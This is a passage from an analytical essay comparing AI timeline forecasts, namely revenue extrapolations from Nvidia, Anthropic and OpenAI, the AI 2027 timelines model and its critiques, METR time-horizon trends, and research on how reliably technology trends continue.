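| Constant percentage | 7 years | 5.3 years | Early 2032 |
| Slowing by 30% with each doubling | 28 years | 14 years | 2040 |
| Linear | 250 years | 83 years | About 2110 |

Constant percentage growth gives almost the same date as it did two years ago, which was around the end of 2031. The linear date has moved more than 160 years earlier, because Nvidia added $235 billion of annualised revenue in the past year, almost three times Erdil's linear pace.

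The middle row assumes that the next doubling takes as long as the last one did. If growth starts to slow immediately, the wait is 19 years instead of 14. The wait also varies with the size of the slowdown, from 9 years at 20 percent per doubling to 22 years at 40 percent.

The next table compares the rules with two years of actual results. It gives Nvidia's quarterly revenue in billions of dollars, starting from $35.1 billion in October 2024.

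| Rule | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, adding $5 billion a quarter | 55 | 75 |
| Doubling every year | 70 | 140 |
| Doubling in the first year, then slowing by 30% with each doubling | 70 | 117 |
| Actual revenue | 57 | 116 |

After one year the linear rule looked right, because NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion, close to the straight line and well below a doubling. But a linear forecast for the following year would have been about a third too low.

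Nvidia's revenue for October 2026 is almost exactly what Erdil's rule predicts, which supports his forecast. But under the rule, growth slows from 100 percent in the first year to 66 percent in the second, whereas Nvidia's growth rose from 62 percent to 103 percent, which counts against the forecast. Because growth sped up, recalculating from today's growth rate makes his date twelve years earlier.

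Growth may be about to slow. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, double the $65 billion it forecast for the same quarter a year earlier. But Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) notes that the quarter has an extra week. Without that week, the forecast is about $121 billion, only 4 percent more than revenue in the previous quarter, when it rose 20 percent. Companies often forecast cautiously, so one figure is weak evidence of a slowdown.

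### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue is closer to what Erdil wanted to measure than Nvidia's, because they sell AI itself rather than equipment for producing it. Their revenue is also smaller, faster growing and less well documented than Nvidia's.

| Date | Anthropic, annualised | OpenAI, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | – | $10 billion (press) |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion (company) | Over $20 billion (press) |
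| March–April 2026 | Over $30 billion (company) | $24 billion (company) |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion (company) | – |
| September 2026 | $71 billion (filing) | $50 billion (press) |
| Latest | $81 billion, end of October (filing) | $50 billion, end of November (press) |

Anthropic's figures up to May come from announcements collected by the blogger Willison (2026). The later ones come from its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI has not published its accounts. Christopher's *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* cites the company's statement in March that it earned $2 billion a month. The figures for 2025 are from The Tech Portal's *OpenAI confidentially files for IPO through draft S-1 submission to US SEC* (2026). NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, which relies on a report in The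 Guardian, gives the November figure and says revenue had been flat since September, leaving it almost 20 percent below OpenAI's target.

Annualised revenue is easy to misread. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, according to an unnamed source cited by Reuters Breakingviews and quoted by Willison. OpenAI uses another method. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had put OpenAI at $70 billion by applying a reported 70 percent rise to an estimate of $40 billion for August, when the real figure was about $50 billion. A forecaster who used the $70 billion figure would have started half a doubling too high and, worse, would have concluded that revenue had risen by three quarters in about a month.

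Anthropic's filing also reports ordinary revenue, which is not multiplied up to an annual figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026) gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic says its third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier.

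If that rate continued, Anthropic's revenue would exceed last year's world output before the end of 2029. Even people who expect very short timelines have reason to doubt that one company's sales will reach that level by then, so growth must slow.

Anthropic's revenue growth has already begun to slow. Its revenue grew about 2.4-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by 47 percent from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when rivals' models were better in practice, and expects growth to pick up again. Customers lost to a rival are weak evidence about demand for AI in general, so the two companies' combined revenue is a better series to extend.

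Their combined revenue rose from about $29 billion at the end of 2025 to about $131 billion at the end of October 2026, doubling every 4.6 months. The $20 trillion threshold is 7.3 doublings away, so they would reach it in mid-2029 at the same pace, or in 2037 with Erdil's slowdown. But in October alone, with OpenAI flat, the total rose only from $121 billion to $131 billion. At that rate, it would double about every nine months and reach $20 trillion in early 2032, the same date that constant growth at Nvidia gives. A single month is far too short to rely on, but it shows how much the date depends on which months a forecaster uses.

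### Chips bought and chips used

A critic can object that Nvidia's revenue measures what investors hope AI will earn, since companies buy chips before they have customers for the output. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, or $430 billion annualised, more than three times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn together. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of the quarter's data-centre sales to the companies that run the largest data centres and $47.5 billion to other buyers, mainly smaller cloud providers and industrial firms. Some of these buyers use the chips in their own products, so not all of the gap reflects unused capacity.

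Some of the industry's revenue also comes from money that suppliers invested in their customers. Nvidia held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies in October 2026, and its investments include Anthropic, which runs its models partly on Nvidia's chips. Such financing can raise sales without anyone outside the industry paying more for AI.

Chip sales also depend on credit, so they could fall even while AI kept improving. Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion, almost all of it on computing. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its suppliers rely on outside financing and may delay or reduce capacity if they can't get it.

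The best reply is that customers' spending is catching up with chip purchases. In late 2025, Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue was about seven times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. A year later, the ratio had fallen to 3.3. It should have risen if chip purchases were getting further ahead of use.

The filing also casts some doubt on one of Erdil's premises. In 2025 he estimated that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year, close to world output per person, for each chip equivalent to an H100, then a standard Nvidia model. That amount had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, although models had improved enormously. He concluded that better models did not make each chip more valuable, and that revenue grew only because companies installed more chips.

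Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from about 50 cents in the first half of 2025 to about $1.80 in the first half of 2026, then slipped in the third quarter. Other companies' ratios may differ, and the number of chips a dollar buys can change. Still, a rise of that size is hard to explain unless better models earn more from the same hardware.

### Whether growth like this can last

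Erdil's main precedent for a slowdown is the dot-com boom. Internet companies' annual revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, which is about ten doublings in ten years. Growth then became ten times slower. Their revenue is still below $10 trillion, and Erdil counts at most two further doublings since 2000 after adjusting for inflation. At the 1990s rate, those two doublings would have happened by 2002.

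Nvidia's revenue is getting close to the level at which internet revenue stalled. At its current growth rate, its annualised revenue will pass $800 billion in about nine months. The comparison is rough because Nvidia is one company rather than an industry, and the figures are not adjusted for a quarter-century of inflation.

The dot-com boom is also only one case, and Erdil chose it because growth stopped. He doesn't say how many industries growing this fast continued for another five or six doublings. Few companies can have done so starting from hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, since they would soon need a noticeable share of the world's income. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors its growth rate could decline.

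A defender of the short forecast can answer that AI has a larger market, because employers already pay the $20 trillion as wages, and AI that could do the work would compete for that money. Erdil partly agrees. He thinks AI can eventually grow past the limits that stopped the dot-com boom, because automated work would produce more chips and capital, which would automate more work. But he expects this to speed up growth only after AI has automated much of the economy, which would be too late to bring the date forward by much. People with shorter timelines expect AI to accelerate its own development well before then.

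Nvidia is planning for more growth over the next year or so. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and it expects to fulfil $203 billion of them in the financial year that begins in early 2027. A supplier's orders are some evidence about next year's sales, but almost none about the four doublings after that.

### What AI would charge

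Erdil's threshold assumes that AI will earn about as much as the people it replaces. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of their wages, and customers bought no more work than before, its revenue would be $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion. Nvidia's revenue would reach $2 trillion in about two years at constant percentage growth, two and a half with Erdil's slowdown, and six and a half if it grew each year by the same dollar amount as last year. The dates from these growth rules differ by almost eighty years at $20 trillion but by less than five at $2 trillion, so the price of AI labour matters as much as the choice of curve.

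He expects a high price because AI's advantage shrinks as it takes on work that human brains do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at longer research tasks. The last tasks AI learns may at first cost as much as hiring a person. Customers would also buy more work if it were cheaper, which would offset part of the fall in price, though how much more they would buy is unknown.

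Revenue can also grow without AI coming closer to doing every remote job. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from Claude Code, a programming tool. About $3 billion of OpenAI's annualised revenue comes from advertising in ChatGPT, where advertisers pay for people's attention and not for work. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers who trained models on Claude's answers.

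These products could earn hundreds of billions of dollars while AI remained unable to do most office jobs. They could hardly earn $20 trillion, which is Erdil's estimate of the wages for all remote work, because programming is only one part of that work. This objection therefore does little to weaken the threshold, but it does weaken the case for extrapolating the growth rate. If programming is the easiest large market for AI, revenue will grow more slowly once most programmers have the tools, unless AI becomes good enough to sell as widely in other occupations.

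A forecast from revenue can also make the opposite error and date an AI ability too late, because employers take time to test a new system, change how they work and decide whom they no longer need to hire. If AI learned to do all remote work in 2030, its revenue might not reach the threshold until years later.

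## AI 2027 and what its authors added to the trend

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of the near future. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI in March 2027 that outperforms its best programmers, and AI far beyond human ability soon follows. The timelines model behind the scenario starts from METR's task-length trend and adds two assumptions about causes: long tasks get easier for AI to master as it improves, and AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Because METR had released its paper only weeks earlier, many readers took the 2027 date to be a simple extrapolation of METR's trend.

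The team had formed its views before the graph appeared. In the discussion under Cole Wyeth's critical post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Kokotajlo said the scenario was almost final when METR's paper came out. The graph pushed his own forecast slightly later. His median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by the time of the discussion, though he said most of that change had other causes.

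### The timelines model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming involved in AI research, though it need not choose which experiments to run. The company must be able to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer using 5 percent of its computing power, and each copy must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

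Their simpler method extends METR's 80% time horizon. The table gives their middle estimates.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 working years | 1.5 working months |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that it is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
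| Chance that it is slower than exponential | 10% | 10% |
| Speed of algorithmic progress with a superhuman coder | 8.5 times | 5.5 times |

AI 2027 also added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run trend of about seven months and the faster pace since 2024. The threshold is much more of a guess, and Lifland's 80 percent range for it ran from one month to 1,200 years. He thought an AI that could do six months of real work would be enough, but he raised this to ten years on METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work and METR timed them using people unfamiliar with the code.

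In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so *n* doublings take

**4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months**

The speed-up from AI doing research applies in every case, including the one called exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI would speed up only the algorithmic half. Algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 times its speed without AI and rises to the figure in the last row as a superhuman coder gets closer.

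### How the date moves without the added terms

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 73 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, it takes 37 months. The next table includes the smaller adjustments and the research speed-up, calculated the way Lifland intended, without a coding error described below.

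| Threshold | Growth of the horizon | Without research speed-up | With research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 working years | Superexponential | July 2028 | April 2027 |
| 10 working years | Exponential | July 2031 | April 2029 |
| 1.5 working months | Superexponential | November 2027 | January 2027 |
| 1.5 working months | Exponential | February 2029 | December 2027 |

Removing the superexponential term makes Lifland's date two years later if AI speeds up research and three years later if it doesn't. Jurkovic's threshold is only ten doublings away, so his date becomes 11 to 15 months later. With Lifland's threshold, no superexponential term and no research speedup from AI, the date is July 2031, more than four years after OpenBrain's breakthrough in the story.

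These are single runs that use the middle value of every input. The full model runs thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. Lifland's median from the full model was August 2027, with an 80 percent range from October 2025 to 2039. After accounting for factors the model left out, he put his overall median at 2030 and Jurkovic put his at 2028. The year 2027 was among the most likely single years, a weaker claim than the scenario's title suggests.

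Lifland had more confidence in another method, which lists the obstacles between today's AI and a superhuman coder. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems, and estimates how long each remaining obstacle would take to overcome at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's middle estimates include 18 months for AI to manage month-long projects, 6 to work without automatic feedback, and 3 to handle large codebases, and they total about 42 months. The middle estimates from forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, total 75 months, and their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032.

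This is the kind of inside view Kahneman warned about. Lifland added 5.5 months for unforeseen obstacles, and FutureSearch added nearly 15.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal argued that physicists expect a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good record against data before they rely on it, and that this one had neither. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, AI Futures Project, replied in detail in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

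The superexponential curve drew the sharpest criticism. Under the formula above, the doublings get short so quickly that infinitely many fit into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, and it would do so on the same date if it had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The authors replied that the starting horizon shouldn't be changed alone, because if doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI would also have a much longer first doubling.

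That answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on the choice of 10 percent, and the original model included no uncertainty about that figure. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, Lifland's 16.3 doublings would take 51 months instead of 37. At 15 percent, they would take 28 months.

METR's data couldn't settle the choice. titotal fitted two curves to the record, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed that many different lines fit the data. Another critic thought it unreasonable to put more than about 5 percent weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. The authors largely agreed about the evidence, saying that the data gave little support for superexponential growth and that their reasons for expecting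 it were conceptual.

Later results haven't shown which curve fits better either. Without any research speed-up, the model's middle values predict an 80% horizon in September 2026 of 4 hours with exponential growth and about 7 hours with superexponential growth. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 8 hours if the ratio between the two is five, which was typical of the models in METR's 2025 paper. If the ratio is closer to eleven, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is under 4 hours. Either way, the guess of a 4.5-month doubling time was much closer than METR's long-run trend, which would have given about an hour and a half.

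When titotal extended the model backwards, it also implied that AI had slowed research down before 2025, because of a mistake in the code. Lifland had meant algorithmic progress to be 1.87 times as fast as without AI at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing this alone made his median nine months later. Another reader, Peter Johnson, prompted further changes, the largest of which better accounted for diminishing returns to research. With all the corrections, Lifland's median under the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

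The authors called revisions of this size normal in a young field. The new date was well inside the original range. But the corrections nearly doubled the expected wait, from 28 months to 55, without any new evidence about AI.

Some of the dispute was about presentation. The project's best-known graph, a steep curve drawn through METR's data points, was a simplified illustration rather than output from the forecasting model. Each doubling was meant to be 15 percent easier than the last, and the graph had a coding error of its own. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, had cited new AI models that landed near the curve as modest support for the forecast. The authors apologised for the graph. They added that the forecasting model had predicted slower progress in 2025 than the curve showed, so comparing the new AI models with its output would have made their forecast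 look even better.

They also defended publishing a model this uncertain. They argued that someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about when AI will transform work, and that a flawed calculation plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of making the model, but it doesn't show that the model's dates are more accurate than a simpler model's.

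### Why growth might be superexponential

AI 2027 mainly argues that if an AI is ever able to do every task human experts can, however long the task takes a person, the time horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Such an AI would have no finite time horizon, and a quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. METR's 2025 paper makes the same argument.

In an early post, the AI Futures Project explains the change by saying that people finish long projects with a few general skills, such as planning, splitting up the work and changing course when something fails. Someone who can run a one-year project this way needs few new skills for a two-year one, but going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take a lot of new specialist knowledge.

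Lifland tried to put numbers on this by judging how difficult different steps were before checking what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 7 percent easier than the last. His comparison of weeks with years implied 30 percent. He concluded that the model's curve probably bends too early, though he did not call his judgements strong evidence.

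The argument from infinity is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish when the growth speeds up. The horizon could double at a steady rate until it reached ten working years and only then grow faster, in which case the term would not affect when a superhuman coder arrives. The authors accept that this is conceivable, but they expect the change to show earlier. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog also disputed the premise, arguing that a superhuman AI needs only a longer horizon than one person could manage in a lifetime, which is finite.

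In a later exchange, titotal asked what could cause such rapid improvement. With the model's middle values, the horizon would go from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, which is too little time to train a new model or gather much new data. The authors would answer that tasks of the two lengths require almost the same skills, so hardly any improvement is needed, but nobody has measured whether this is true. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch below 30 minutes, which shows that doublings can differ greatly in difficulty. However, their data end at about 30 hours, and Lifland expects growth to become clearly superexponential at horizons somewhere between weeks and months.

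Superexponential growth may already have begun on one kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* claims that the 50% horizon on these tasks is well into it. On a precisely specified software project, an AI can write tests, run them and keep correcting itself, so a mistake seldom ruins the whole job. The same post says that AI's judgement is still fairly poor and that this limits it on many other tasks. Writing software to a specification is a large part of a superhuman coder's job, but AI 2027's argument was about planning and judgement in general, and growth on easy-to-verify tasks is weaker evidence for that argument.

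### Where the straight line ends

Wyeth objected to people who presented very short timelines as an outside view. He thought human-level AI must be able to invent important new ideas, which takes a person at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctoral thesis. By that standard, METR's graph pointed to human-level AI some time between 2030 and 2040. AI 2027 gets there earlier because AI first accelerates AI research, and Wyeth wrote that this is "no longer a straight-lines-on-graphs argument".

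He was right, because a forecaster has to know a good deal about how research works to predict what happens to METR's trend line once AI does part of the research. In the table above, the research speed-up accounts for 27 months under exponential growth and Lifland's threshold.

Wyeth also found the argument circular. Current AI research looks to him like fast trial and error. Automated programmers could certainly speed that up, he argued, but this brings human-level AI closer only if trial and error leads there. One commenter replied that in about five years the same kind of research had taken machines from being unable to hold a conversation to writing programs, so the burden of proof was on those who expected it to stop working.

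He also objected that METR's graph already included any help AI had given programmers. This is true, but it hardly affects the model, in which that help amounts to about 10 percent of algorithmic progress in early 2025 and nearly all of the assumed speed-up comes later.

In 2026, Wyeth added a note to the top of his post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" but did not specify what he was wrong about. In the original discussion, he had said that progress seemed to be slowing, and that he would change his mind if METR's results held up or AI began to produce novel insights. Time horizons have since grown faster than METR's long-run trend, which counts against his doubts about the pace of progress. However, the model of AI speeding up research is still not an extrapolation.

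### Later models and grades

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. The new milestone is an "automated coder", which no longer has to be 30 times faster than people.

The newer AI Futures Model is just as sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing only the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It considers this far too much weight to put on time horizons. Its own model has 8 adjustable inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and makes little use of horizons. It still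 predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032, so a short timeline doesn't require superexponential growth in time horizons. Both models assume that AI will speed up its own development.

By April 2026 the project's forecasters had moved their dates earlier again, with medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder. The project has also compared the scenario with actual events, estimating real progress at first at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace and later at about 75 percent.

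OpenBrain develops its superhuman coder 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75 percent it would take 31 months, until November 2027. Both dates are earlier than the forecasters' own medians. These dates assume that the later acceleration also happens at 65 or 75 percent of the scenario's speed, but the grades cover only the early part of the story, when AI contributes little to research.

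### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best way to measure this would be an experiment that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers and found that early-2025 AI tools slowed them down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer tools speed developers up, but that the method no longer works well because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. The true gain was therefore probably larger than METR recorded.

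Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's impressions. When METR (2026) asked people by what factor AI tools had changed the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2. The median answer for speed was higher, at 3, because working faster on less important things adds less value. Asked to look back, respondents put the factor for value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

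Companies' internal surveys have the same weakness. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that automated research posed little risk as of February 2026, and found that the company's survey of its own staff was too small and too crude to show much. METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The AI 2027 model depends on this period of acceleration before full automation.

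Another estimate is based on the amount of code written. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. The result assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before and that the same job takes no more lines. AI often writes long-winded code, so this assumption could easily be wrong. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed.

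Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. A partly redacted METR study from November reportedly suggests a speed-up of about two times at the company. The findings may be compatible if METR's figure describes researchers' work, because twice as much work does not produce twice as much progress. Even if algorithms improved twice as fast, overall progress in the original AI 2027 model would be only 1.5 times as fast, because the model attributes half of all progress to computing power.

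In the corrected version of that model, Lifland's middle values imply that by September 2026 algorithms should have been improving 1.3 times as fast as without AI if the horizon grows exponentially, or 1.9 times if it grows superexponentially. A doubling in the speed of algorithmic progress would therefore favour superexponential growth, but a doubling of each researcher's output could fit either, depending on how often research has to wait for computing power.

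## What the forecasts share and where they part

The dates in the preceding sections run from 2027 to 2392. The table lists the main ones and adds one from Epoch AI's Direct Approach. That model resembles Cotra's, but it estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from scaling laws instead of from the brain. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's median as 2036 if past trends in its inputs continue, but adds that this isn't the overall view of Epoch AI's staff.

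| Forecast | Quantity extended | Endpoint | Growth rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | Share of the distance covered | Median subfield at human level | Same amount each year | 2392 |
| AI Impacts' 2016 survey | Share of the distance covered | Median subfield at human level | Same amount each year | 2056 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute | Enough to train transformative AI, judged from the brain | About 2.5-fold a year after 2025, with limits | 2050 |
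| Direct Approach | Compute | Enough to train transformative AI, judged from scaling laws | Past trends continue | 2036 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Effective compute | Another step like GPT-2 to GPT-4 | About tenfold a year | End of 2027 |
| Kwa and colleagues | 50% time horizon | Working month | Doubling every 207 days | Mid-2029 |
| Trend from GPT-6 Astra | 50% time horizon | Working year | Doubling every 3.6 months | May 2028 |
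| Lifland, simpler method, corrected | 80% time horizon | Ten working years | Partly superexponential, with AI speeding up research | November 2029 |
| Erdil's threshold | Nvidia's revenue | $20 trillion a year | Constant percentage | Early 2032 |
| Erdil's threshold | Nvidia's revenue | $20 trillion a year | Slowing by 30% with each doubling | 2040 |
| Erdil's threshold | Nvidia's revenue | $20 trillion a year | Same amount each year | About 2110 |

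The dates refer to different events. An AI that succeeds at half of all month-long software tasks could exist years before one that can do every remote job. But this explains only part of the spread, since the last three rows use the same event and dataset and still differ by almost eighty years.

### Hanson's survey as a trend line

It is tempting to read the first row as the outside view and the later ones as theories about AI. But Hanson's date comes from extending a trend too. Any straight-line forecast divides the distance left by the yearly gain:

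**years left = (endpoint − present value) / gain per year**

In Hanson's survey, the endpoint is 1, the present value is the fraction *f*, and the gain per year is *f*/*T*. Dividing the remaining 1 − *f* by the yearly gain gives *T*(1 − *f*)/*f*, which is his rule. The survey therefore differs from the other rows in the quantity being extrapolated and in how that quantity is assumed to grow. Calling one side's method an outside view and the other's an inside view doesn't help to choose between them.

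Whether a straight-line forecast is pessimistic depends on the scale on which the line is straight. Some forecasters extend the Epoch Capabilities Index in a straight line, by 14 points a year, and METR's trend is straight when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI and METR calculate their scales from test results. Hanson's respondents each used a private scale, and nobody knows whether "5 percent of the way" meant 5 percent of the discoveries needed or 5 percent of the final ability. Assuming equal yearly steps is right only if fields move by equal steps on that scale, and most researchers in the 2016 survey thought that their subfield was speeding up.

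The forecasts in the first two rows use the same quantity and the same rule, but they are 336 years apart because different people answered. Of all the forecasts, Hanson's depends most on who supplied the data.

### How well technology trends have lasted

All of these forecasts assume that some measured growth will continue, including Hanson's, which needs centuries of steady progress. Other technologies give some idea of how safe that assumption is.

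In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available in some past year and comparing the forecast with what followed. The six included the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

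Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Information technology improved faster than the rest but followed the same kind of curve. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 percent a year, so the margins become wide within two decades. A forecast using data up to 2009 put household solar electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and at 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

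A law that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so poor that the team dropped it from the final comparison. This should worry anyone who builds an elaborate timelines model, such as the AI Futures Model, which has 33 adjustable inputs.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost moves each year by an average step plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and extends that average τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured against the variance of one year's shock, is

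**(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)**

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The τ²/*m* term comes from misjudging the slope, and it is the larger of the two when the record is short. The table gives the square root of the formula, so an entry of 4.5 means an error 4.5 times as large as a typical yearly shock.

| Years ahead | Slope from 5 yearly changes | Slope from 16 yearly changes |
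|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

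They also found that the technologies that improved fastest had the largest shocks. Their fitted relationship gives a rough way to judge METR's record. For a horizon that doubles every 207 days, a forecast based on six years of data should miss by a factor of about 3.5 after 17 months. The long-run trend missed GPT-6 Astra by a factor of four. By this estimate, the miss was ordinary, and forecasters should expect others like it in either direction. The comparison is loose, since none of the 53 technologies improved that fast and METR's horizon measures task length rather than cost.

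Selection bias makes the record of trend extrapolation less reassuring. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept those whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole period, which excluded crude oil and nuclear power. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled might also have been excluded, so the sample probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. The AI trends that people discuss are subject to a similar bias, because people rarely argue about one that has stalled.

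The other limitation is that the record contains no case in which a trend showed when a technology would become able to do something new. It only supports extending a measured trend for a decade or so. Solar modules, for example, became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, but their function stayed the same.

A long exponential trend can also depend on a succession of different innovations. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the computing needs of genetics, describes Moore's law for chips as a series of S-shaped curves, each produced by a different innovation and each rising quickly before levelling off. Reasoning models may have added a curve of this kind to AI progress, on top of the one from larger training runs. If so, the trend will last as long as researchers keep finding successors, and its smoothness so far doesn't help predict when they will fail to find one.

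### What would have to keep growing

Nagy and colleagues explain why Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly. If cost falls at a constant rate *a* while cumulative production grows at a constant rate *g*, cost is inversely proportional to cumulative production raised to the power *a*/*g*, so the same data fit both laws. Production grew roughly exponentially in most of their 62 cases. The laws' forecasts differ only when production growth slows, because Wright's law then predicts a slower fall in cost and Moore's law does not.

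AI has the same ambiguity. METR plots time horizons against the calendar, but compute was growing exponentially all the while. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if compute is what counts. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute, so after a short delay algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the model then implies

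**future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)**

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. If the number of human researchers also matters, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent.

For evidence, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same. Ten times the training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with signs of levelling off at the top. They don't consider evidence from only two families decisive.

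They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the one-month horizon at 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033, and at 80 percent success it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. If returns to compute are levelling off, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon slips by seven years instead of two.

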